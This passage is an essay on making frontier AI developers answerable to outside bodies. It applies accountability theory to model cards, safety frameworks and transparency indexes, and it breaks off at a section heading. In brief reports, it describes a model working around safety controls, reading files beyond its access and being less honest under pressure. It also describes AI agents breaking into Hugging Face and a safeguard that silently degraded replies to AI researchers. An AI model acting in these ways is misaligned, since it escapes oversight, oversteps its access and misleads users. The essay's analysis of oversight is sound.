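# Making Frontier AI Developers Answerable to Outside Bodies

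## What does it mean for an AI company to answer to an outside body?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. Such a company is answerable when a body outside it can learn what it did, demand reasons, judge those reasons and bring about consequences. Scholars of politics and public administration developed this idea to describe how ministers, civil servants and public agencies explain themselves to parliaments, courts and auditors. A growing literature now applies it to AI.

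Outsiders depend on frontier AI developers for most of what they know about the models. Anyone can question a released chatbot, and researchers learn a good deal that way, but they cannot see which data went into it, which tests the company ran before release, what its staff disagreed about, or what an unreleased model can do. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes the general problem as an information asymmetry, in which the people doing the work know the details and the people overseeing them often cannot get those details without their cooperation. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that companies also change a model's internal parameters, safety layers and standing instructions after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

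*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, however, that companies already produce much of this information for their own operations, so sharing it takes fairly little extra work. Outsiders have difficulty getting the information and then getting an explanation of it.

Developers and their overseers now rely mainly on four instruments. A model card, or system card, is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Whether a company that uses these instruments is answering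 to anyone depends on who receives the information and what the recipient can do in response.

### The parts of an accountability relationship

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to give him a count of what they possessed. Today the word mostly refers to the powerful accounting to those they affect. Kun finds an early case of this in the Magna Carta of 1215, which let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring an offence to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force.

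The definition of accountability that has most influenced recent writing on AI comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), his article about the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

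The actor is the person or organisation that owes the account. In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to work out who did what. Bovens notes that courts and regulators often get round this by calling the organisation as a whole to account. For frontier AI, then, the actor is the company rather than the model, which has no reputation to lose and cannot pay a fine. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) lists blaming the computer among four barriers to accountability that co-author Helen Nissenbaum first described in 1996. Such blame draws attention away from the people who could have answered for what happened.

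The forum is the body to which the actor owes the account, such as a regulator, court, auditor, parliament or, more loosely, the public. It need not have appointed the actor or delegated any power to it, just as a court has done neither for most people who appear before it. This matters for private companies because voters do not delegate power to them as they do to ministers. Bovens does insist that the account go to a specific forum. Many schemes for reporting to "the public" are therefore doubtful cases of accountability, since there may be no identifiable body that receives the report, can debate it with the actor and has the standing to judge it.

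The actor must also have a duty to explain and justify its conduct. That means saying what happened and how, and then why it was acceptable, which is harder because it invites disagreement. The duty can be legal, but Bovens also allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit, provided the actor feels bound to come forward and is not free to give whatever account it pleases. So whether an AI company that volunteers for an audit meets the definition depends largely on whether it can drop out, or stop answering, once the questions become awkward.

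The forum must also be able to question the actor and to challenge whether its information is adequate and its conduct legitimate. In this external interrogation, the forum chooses the questions and can follow up on the answers. A list of frequently asked questions that a company writes for its own website does not qualify, because the company chooses the questions and readers cannot follow up. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, treat interrogation as one of three necessary conditions for accountability. The other two are that the parties recognise the forum's authority and that the forum's scrutiny limits the actor's power.

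A forum may approve an annual account or condemn a policy, which is partly why Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than punishment. Consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a forced resignation, a blocked decision or a ruined public image. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for instance, typically exposes waste and recommends changes, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

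### A minister before a committee

These parts fall into three stages. In the information stage, the forum learns what the actor did. In the justification stage, which Bovens calls debating, the forum asks questions and the actor must give reasons. In the consequences stage, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences it did not choose.

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows how the stages depend on each other. A transport ministry buys a new railway signalling system. It arrives two years late at twice the price, and in its first month a fault stops trains across half the country. A parliamentary committee summons the minister.

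The ministry first hands over the contract, the payment records and its engineers' reports. Committee members then question the minister in public. One asks why the ministry chose a supplier with so little experience, and the minister replies that its bid was the lowest. Another has found a memo in which an engineer warned about this fault, and asks who read it. The minister says that a senior official did and judged the risk to be small. The member asks what evidence the official had for that, and the minister has to answer that too. Some weeks later the committee publishes a report concluding that the ministry ignored a sound warning. Parliament can then insist on changes to how the ministry buys equipment, or call for the minister to resign.

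If the committee had never received the file, the minister would still have appeared before it and members could still have asked hard questions, but only about what they had read in the newspapers. Nobody would have asked about the memo, because nobody outside the ministry would have known it existed, and any judgement would have rested on guesswork.

Now suppose that parliament has the file and can force a resignation, but cannot question anyone. It reads the memo and forces the minister to resign. Perhaps the memo concerned an earlier version of the system and the official was right to set it aside, in which case parliament has punished a sensible decision. Or perhaps the official routinely discounts such warnings and has done so on three other contracts. A question or two would have revealed either fact. Documents record what an organisation did far better than they record why, so a forum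 that cannot ask questions has to guess the reasons.

Finally, Bovens distinguishes holding an actor to account from the "non-committal provision of information" by the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone uses them. If the committee's conclusions could make no difference, it would still learn something from the minister's file and three hours of answers. But next time the ministry might send a thinner file, or a junior official with no authority to speak, and no one would be penalized.

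In the version of the case most relevant to AI companies, the ministry announces its own inquiry. It decides what the inquiry will look at, selects the documents, writes the findings and accepts its own recommendations. The process resembles the committee's because it includes information, reasons, a judgement and some consequences, but a single party occupies both roles. This is self-accountability, in which the actor sets the standard, selects the evidence, judges the result and decides what follows. Novelli and colleagues write that "to be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all."

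Internal review can still have value. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that openness inside an organisation does not amount to public accountability unless outsiders have some right to obtain information and impose sanctions. Internal records can, however, contribute to public accountability if an auditor has the right to inspect them and another body has the right to act on the auditor's findings. The minutes of a developer's internal safety committee would be valuable in the same way if outside bodies could demand them and act on what they found.

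### Is it accountability if nothing can follow?

Theorists disagree about whether accountability must include consequences. Novelli and colleagues summarise two of the best-known schemes, both of which include some kind of consequence. Andreas Schedler divides political accountability into information, justification and punishment, while Richard Mulgan divides it into information, discussion and rectification. Bovens agrees with Mulgan that consequences are part of the concept. Other writers hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, whether or not a judgement follows.

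The political scientist Staffan Lindberg argues that accountability requires the power to sanction. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, lists five conditions that he takes most of the literature to share: an agent who gives the account, a domain that the account covers, a principal who receives it, the principal's right to require information and justification, and the principal's right to sanction an agent who fails to provide them. Some scholars of "societal accountability", meaning pressure from citizens' groups and the media, drop the fifth condition. Lindberg replies that decision-makers will then disclose only what they are comfortable disclosing, so that in effect they hold themselves to account as much or as little as they like.

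Lindberg requires less than Schedler does. His concept requires a right to punish a refusal to explain a decision, but not a right to punish the decision itself. His example is the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. Ombudsmen typically cannot penalise an agency for a bad decision, but they can go to court if it refuses to hand over information or give its reasons.

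The difference would matter for an AI regulator that can fine a developer for withholding its test results but has no power over the decision to release the model. The developer is accountable to that regulator on Lindberg's definition, but not on the stricter view that he attributes to Schedler. Bovens would probably call the developer accountable, since a damaging public finding can be a consequence in his sense. Kun writes that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", but accepts either a penalty for silence or one that follows a judgement. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, warn engineers that such differences in definition greatly affect what they need to build and so should be explicit, and the same advice applies to people who draft laws.

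Each position has a weakness. Under Lindberg's minimum, a company could answer every question fully and candidly and then carry on as before. Having to give reasons to a critical audience restrains people somewhat, but it may not restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release. Bovens's broad notion of consequences can include too much. If bad press is enough, almost any public statement by a famous company exposes it to consequences, and the concept no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another. It seems best to separate two questions that the word "sanction" combines: whether the company must reply, and whether anything can happen to it afterwards that it did not choose.

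Lindberg adds that a forum cannot evaluate conduct, let alone penalise it, without a standard of acceptable conduct and evidence it can verify. His example is a patron who hands out favours to clients. A client may be able to ask what the patron has been doing, but has few ways to check the answer, and the two never agreed on what the patron owed. Outsiders are in much the same position when an AI company promises "appropriate" safeguards and holds the only records of whether they worked.

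### Publishing is not the same as answering

AI companies and their critics both turn first to transparency, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability, though many people use the words as synonyms. Open records are an important precondition for accountability because they may give a forum the facts it needs. But publishing records does not in itself bring scrutiny by any particular forum, and it does not oblige anyone to reply.

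In *Accountability Keywords* (2022), Jonathan Fox, who directs the Accountability Research Center at American University, explains that transparency and accountability are both relational, so one has to ask who owes them to whom, and for what. Fox also reports that people with long experience of broken government promises complain that "accountability" has become a label for official reporting done "just for appearances". His point also applies to model cards, which are addressed to everyone and give no one in particular the right to a follow-up answer. A company can therefore become more transparent without becoming more answerable.

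*SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies that make records open to inspection, cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's conclusion that little evidence supports transparency as an effective accountability mechanism. The problem, according to the survey, is that releasing information doesn't ensure that anyone can use it against a party that misbehaves. A truthful release can also mislead if the publisher has picked the facts to fit a story. But the survey also reports that open records can let people get round a corrupt official audit in countries without effective regulation.

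*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes a similar view of AI. It argues that transparency alone will not remedy the harms that AI contributes to, but that public disclosure makes accountability more likely because governments, journalists, civil society groups and researchers can all use what is disclosed. That seems right, though a published safety test becomes part of an accountability relationship only when someone with independent powers, such as a court or a legislative committee, uses it to demand an explanation.

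People also confuse two senses of accountability, which *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes as a virtue and a mechanism. The virtue is an actor's willingness to act openly, fairly and responsively, while the mechanism is an institutional arrangement through which a forum can hold the actor to account. The first sense is popular in politics because nobody can object to it. Bovens cites a count by Melvin Dubnick, who found the word in the titles of between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, though most of those bills hardly used it again.

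A developer can show accountability as a virtue without being subject to it as a mechanism, and the reverse is also possible. One developer might publish long model cards, welcome critics and change course when they are right, all without any obligation to do so. Outsiders would then have no mechanism to fall back on if new management took a different view. Another might be secretive and grudging, yet operate under a regulator that can seize its records and question its staff. Bovens points out that failure also means something different under each concept. A deficit of accountability as a virtue is bad behaviour, while a deficit of accountability as a mechanism is a loophole in the arrangements, which can exist even when everyone is behaving well. For frontier AI, the second kind of deficit deserves closer attention, because a company's good intentions are hard to check from outside and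 hardest to maintain when candour would hurt the company.

### Responsibility, liability and control

Answerability is the duty to give information and reasons to a forum that can press for more. People often substitute three related ideas for it.

Moral responsibility can exist entirely inside one person's head. An engineer may feel responsible for what a model does, and act well because of it, without ever explaining anything to anyone. Novelli and colleagues treat interrogation as what separates accountability from responsibility, because accountability presupposes scrutiny from an external point of view. A chief executive who announces that the company "takes responsibility" does not give any outside body the right to question it. Because accountability depends on outside scrutiny, a party can also be answerable without being to blame. Cooper and colleagues observe that society sometimes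 designates an accountable party because of its position in a hierarchy, its ability to pay or its capacity to give an explanation. A developer could therefore owe an account of a harm that its customers caused, because nobody else can say how the model works.

Liability is legal exposure to penalties or claims for compensation. A company can be liable without having to explain its conduct. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault, so its explanation may make no difference. It can also pay to settle a claim without explaining itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues call liability without accountability "punishment without proof". A company can also be accountable without being liable, as when a legislative committee spends a day questioning one that has broken no law.

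Control is the widest of the three and covers every means of directing what someone does, including orders, subsidies and statutes. A law that capped the computing power a company may use for training would control that company without requiring it to explain anything. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, exercised by making actors explain themselves, usually after the fact.

Accountability after the fact is less limiting than it sounds, even for a technology whose worst harms might be irreversible, because actors who expect questions tend to adjust their plans beforehand. A forum can also ask for an account early. Bovens mentions parliamentary committees, such as Denmark's very active one, that make ministers justify their positions before they travel to negotiate in Brussels. A decision to release a model is also conduct, so a forum could demand the reasons for it before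 the release takes place.

### Five questions

According to Bovens, legal scholars examining an accountability mechanism ask whether the forum is independent of the actor, has serious powers to investigate and sanction, and is impartial and follows due process. These concerns lead to five questions when combined with Lindberg's conditions and adapted to companies that hold nearly all the evidence about their own products. The questions apply equally to a model card, a safety framework, an audit, an incident report, a regulator's letter and a lawsuit.

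1. Who sets the questions? The justification stage depends on this. If the company decides what to address, it can leave out the subject that matters most, and readers may never notice the omission. In the signalling case, the committee chose to ask about the memo.

2. Who controls access to evidence? Lindberg's requirement of verifiable evidence lies behind this one. A forum that sees only what the company selects can test whether the account is consistent with itself, but hardly whether it is true.

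3. Must the actor reply with reasons? This combines Bovens's duty to justify with Lindberg's minimum, a penalty for refusing. A reply that merely restates the decision does not satisfy it.

4. Can the forum publish its judgement without consent? A judgement that the company can suppress or edit cannot damage its reputation, and it cannot reach a parliament or court that might act on it. This question matters most for forums like the ombudsman, which have few formal powers and rely on others to respond to what they find.

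5. Can consequences follow that the actor did not choose? A company that withdraws a model after criticism has accepted a consequence, but it was free not to. The question is whether anyone else could have brought that about, or something like it, against the company's wishes.

For Bovens, an accountability relationship either exists or doesn't, but one that exists can be more or less adequate. The five questions help with both judgments. If the company decides the answer to all five, the arrangement is self-accountability, however much the company publishes. The minister before the committee is near the opposite end, though even there the ministry knows best which files exist. For many arrangements the answers are mixed. For example, an outside tester might choose all its own questions but still need the developer's permission to publish its findings.

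## Can readers of a model card question the company that wrote it?

Model cards were originally much shorter than the ones frontier developers publish today. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), when most machine-learning models did one narrow job. Their two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), they meant a card to be a page or two long and to break down a model's results by cultural, demographic or physical group. A buyer could then see whether a smile detector worked worse on older faces. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original template's nine headings, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations.

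Mitchell and colleagues hoped, among other things, that model cards would help policymakers and regulators decide which questions to ask about a model. But a card gave its readers no right to answers. The 2024 review reports a concern that cards might suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

Cards have since grown much longer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A card that long gives outsiders far more to ask about, so it matters more whether anyone has to answer their questions.

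### A card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

The card covers tests in seven areas, including weapons, hacking, honesty and general abilities. Some of the results are unflattering, which suggests that the card is not only an advertisement. Anthropic reports that the model occasionally worked around safety controls during internal use, exploited a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it should not have reached, and is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model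 from "very low" to "low".

An outsider could check part of the model card. Anyone with access to Fable 5.1 can run it on a public benchmark and compare the score with Anthropic's, or see how it handles a harmful request. The biology results are much harder to check. Many come from Mythos 5.1 or from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse, and the general public cannot use either. For one test, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the model's RNA designs by the same rubric it had applied to 57 human participants. The RNA sequences are unpublished, which is sensible because a model trained on them could get an inflated score, but readers therefore cannot repeat the test.

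Anthropic withholds other things altogether. It describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. It writes that the model has many weaknesses compared with Anthropic's research staff, but quotes no examples. It also refers to internal measures of how much AI is speeding up its research, but it removed many of them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report as sensitive. Some secrecy is justified, since nobody should publish a working method for evading the checks on DNA orders. But readers can't always tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

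Anthropic also made the decisions that the tests were meant to inform. Under its own safety framework, a model crosses the second biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon. The model matched the best human performers on Dyno's RNA test, but Anthropic concluded that it fell short of CB-2 because expert testers found it weak at original ideas and strategic judgement. Anthropic's main stated reason for thinking that the model cannot replace its researchers is that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to doing so. Both conclusions may well be right, but they rest on the judgement of people inside the company, and an outsider who wanted to test that judgement would need to question those people.

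Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the card for the next version of the model, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not cross CB-2, but asked what kind of higher score would have shown that it did. Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic had supported the same decision in the September card partly by reporting no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz cited a new estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. Mowshowitz could only publish an objection and hope that someone at Anthropic would respond, whereas a parliamentary committee could ask for the unredacted measures.

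Other developers' reports have the same limitation. In a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This comparison is useful if the flags are reliable, but the tasks are internal to OpenAI, so readers have to take it largely on trust.

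### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Readers of a model card can at least see what the company claims. In spring 2025, Google released a frontier model without a model card, although it had promised governments it would report on its models' safety.

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing. The commitments were voluntary, and no court or regulator was responsible for enforcing them.

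Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published nothing about safety testing that day, according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page by PauseAI, a campaign group that criticised the release. Outsiders could try the model, but they had no safety results from Google to compare with their own.

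On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told the technology news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental". A committee could have asked the obvious follow-up question of why that label should matter if anyone can use the model. Journalists could ask the same thing, but Google did not have to reply. Fortune reported on the missing card on 9 April, and PauseAI records that Google left at least one of the magazine's questions unanswered.

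Google published a model card 22 days after the release, according to the news site Howays (2025), which would make the date 16 April. Howays says the card was eight pages long, while Fortune says six and quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". Howays reports that a 17-page document with more on safety followed on 28 April. No outside body had the power to make Google say whether the bad press had led it to publish this second document sooner or whether it had always planned to publish then.

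On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its commitments and asked for a specific timetable for publishing safety evaluations of future models. A spokesperson told TIME by email, "We're fulfilling our public commitments", and added that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Google's models, including Gemini 2.5.

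The parliamentarians and Google therefore disagreed about whether Google had kept its word, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The parliamentarians had signed the open letter as individuals, not as a legislature. Such a letter carries none of a committee's powers, however many members sign it, so Google could respond with a short statement to a magazine.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

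Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares disclosure across the industry rather than for a single release like Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the project's third and latest edition.

The researchers drew up 100 indicators, each a specific kind of information that a company might disclose. Thirty-four concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them; and 36 concern how people use the model and with what effects. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices and scored 13 of them. For six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information themselves, with some help from AI agents.

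The average score was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Of the companies also scored in 2024, Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

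The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% submitted reports in 2024, and only 30% agreed to in 2025.

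The results confirm that model cards are difficult to check from outside. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but often leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. This gap is serious because a model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory.

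xAI is the Index's nearest example of a frontier developer that discloses almost nothing. It scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, but neither did Google or OpenAI. Its low rank may have embarrassed it, but the researchers had no power to make it publish more. Readers learn a great deal more from Anthropic's cards than from a company like xAI, yet they have no more right to a reply from one than from the other.

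The Index puts the same questions to every company and publishes the results whether or not the companies like them, which individual readers of a card cannot easily do. This sometimes gets companies to disclose more. In 2024, the 14 companies that submitted reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But answering is optional, and a company may decline even when it writes at length about its models. Anthropic prepared a report for the Index in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was publishing long system cards.

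### What a public record makes possible

The best case for model cards is that they put a company's claims on the record, where others can test them later. Because Anthropic published its earlier rating of a risk as "very low", readers can see that it has since raised the rating to "low". Researchers can rerun a benchmark and report a different score. A court can compare a company's public statements with its internal documents, and California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI uses the company's public assurances.

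Sometimes a card has an effect within days. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's usefulness for people building frontier language models, for instance when they asked for help designing specialised chips. Users would not be told when this happened. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A reader named Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and Willison objected on 10 June to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down other people's research. Many researchers were angry too, and Anthropic backed down. On 11 June it added a changelog to the card, explaining that it had changed the safeguard and would now send such requests to one of its Opus models instead.

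This is an impressive result for a passage in a 319-page document. Without the card, users might have taken much longer to discover the policy, because it was designed to go unnoticed. But the result depended on Anthropic choosing to disclose the policy and then to change it. If it had kept quiet or ignored the criticism, readers could not have forced it to act.

A public record also has limited value while the company holds all the evidence that might contradict it. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the example of the tobacco industry, which hid data showing that its products were harmful and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. Those claims were public, but they became much more useful to the industry's opponents once there was internal evidence to compare with them. Anderljung and colleagues expect AI developers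 to face similar temptations. A developer may also prefer not to look for problems, they add, so even a completely honest card can omit a danger that nobody at the company tested for.

### Applying the five questions

The company decides most of what its model card covers. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to disclose certain information, but they still have a lot of freedom over what to test and how to describe it. In its September card, Anthropic says it has stopped running a set of automated tests of research ability because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It also intends to drop a test of whether models can evade DNA screening, because it doubts that the results show whether the models' designs would work. These explanations are reasonable, but a reader who thinks the tests are still worth running cannot make Anthropic run them.

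The company also controls most of the evidence, apart from what outsiders can learn by testing the released model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever grants access can, in effect, veto scrutiny.

The company also does not have to reply with reasons. Anthropic gives many reasons in its cards, often in detail, but it chooses which decisions to explain and when to stop. For readers who want to contact the company, the September card has a single line directing them to its Support page. Google gave a reason for its missing card in April 2025 and a general denial in August, and the people asking could not demand anything further in either case.

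Readers do much better on the fourth question, because they can publish their judgement without the company's consent. For example, Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's conclusions, and Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100. This freedom to publish makes cards quite different from confidential briefings, and is why cards can be useful to people with more power than the average reader.

Customers may leave and newspapers may embarrass the company, but readers of a model card cannot impose a penalty or stop a release. That would take a regulator or court with legal powers, which might use the card as evidence.

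## Who judges whether a company has kept to its own safety framework?

In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Fable 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had written that threshold itself, as part of its safety framework, and had revised the wording in May.

A safety framework states in advance what a company should do in response to its findings, whereas a model card reports the findings themselves. The framework could therefore give outsiders the standard of conduct that Lindberg thinks any forum needs, though much depends on who applies the standard and who can change it.

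### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the whole job itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards. A Critical model must have safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

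Suppose OpenAI has a new model nearly ready. Staff first run automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Each test has a cutoff score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for more in-depth work such as laboratory studies. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the group concludes that the model has reached the High threshold, it examines the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Employees who think the company is breaking its policy can complain internally, and outside experts can give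 an opinion if the group asks for one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives more people a chance to object. Every three to six months, staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously.

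Outsiders also have a small part. About once a year, Anthropic hires an organisation to check whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Those reviewers see almost everything and can publish their disagreements, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they leave out confidential details.

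Such reviewers come closer to being a forum than anyone else in either framework. But unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must hold one only when it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated research and when the public version of the report leaves out important evidence. Anthropic can decide without a reviewer whether a model has crossed that threshold, which may well be the most contentious judgement.

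Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same basic structure, with thresholds that it calls Critical Capability Levels.

Companies can also amend their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two people decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate, so they propose changes to the standards they apply.

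To its credit, Anthropic records each change to its safety policy in a public log. In October 2024, it used the log to admit four lapses in its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It responded by extending the deadline to six months because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work. It may have been right, and the three-day delay harmed nobody, but few regulated companies can extend a deadline themselves after missing it.

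Anthropic made a more important change in July 2026. A model crosses the company's automated research threshold if it could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The company clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It wants the threshold to detect a runaway acceleration, and a steady rate gives little sign of one. This is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but two months later Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 below the threshold partly because it had seen no sustained doubling. Anyone who disputes such a finding, as Mowshowitz did for the next model, has to argue against a definition that the company revised that summer.

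### The promise to pause training

Anthropic has also withdrawn a promise to pause training. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered the case where a model in training became dangerous enough that its theft would be a serious risk, but the company could not yet protect it properly. Anthropic wrote that it would then "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of protections against theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, in 2023, had committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

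Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", except in two situations. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

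Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

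This argument has some force. A company that no longer expects to keep a promise does better to admit it than to leave the promise on its website. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, but promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

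However, the new text is much harder to break. In 2025 an outsider could have said that continuing to train a certain kind of model without certain protections would be a breach. There is no obvious event that would breach a promise to "strongly consider" something. Anthropic had said the older policy helped satisfy its commitments to the White House and at the Seoul summit, but neither set of commitments gave anyone the power to object when the policy changed.

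In August 2026, OpenAI faced a test of its promise to halt. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, was Critical for cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to both. OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and allowed other work on Astra to resume only under stricter isolation and monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

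These measures were expensive, but the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In its announcement, the company did not explain whether the new controls met that standard, though it did say it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting it now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. A fixed standard would be most useful to outsiders at this stage, when a company also has the most reason to want a different one.

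### Two companies hold back

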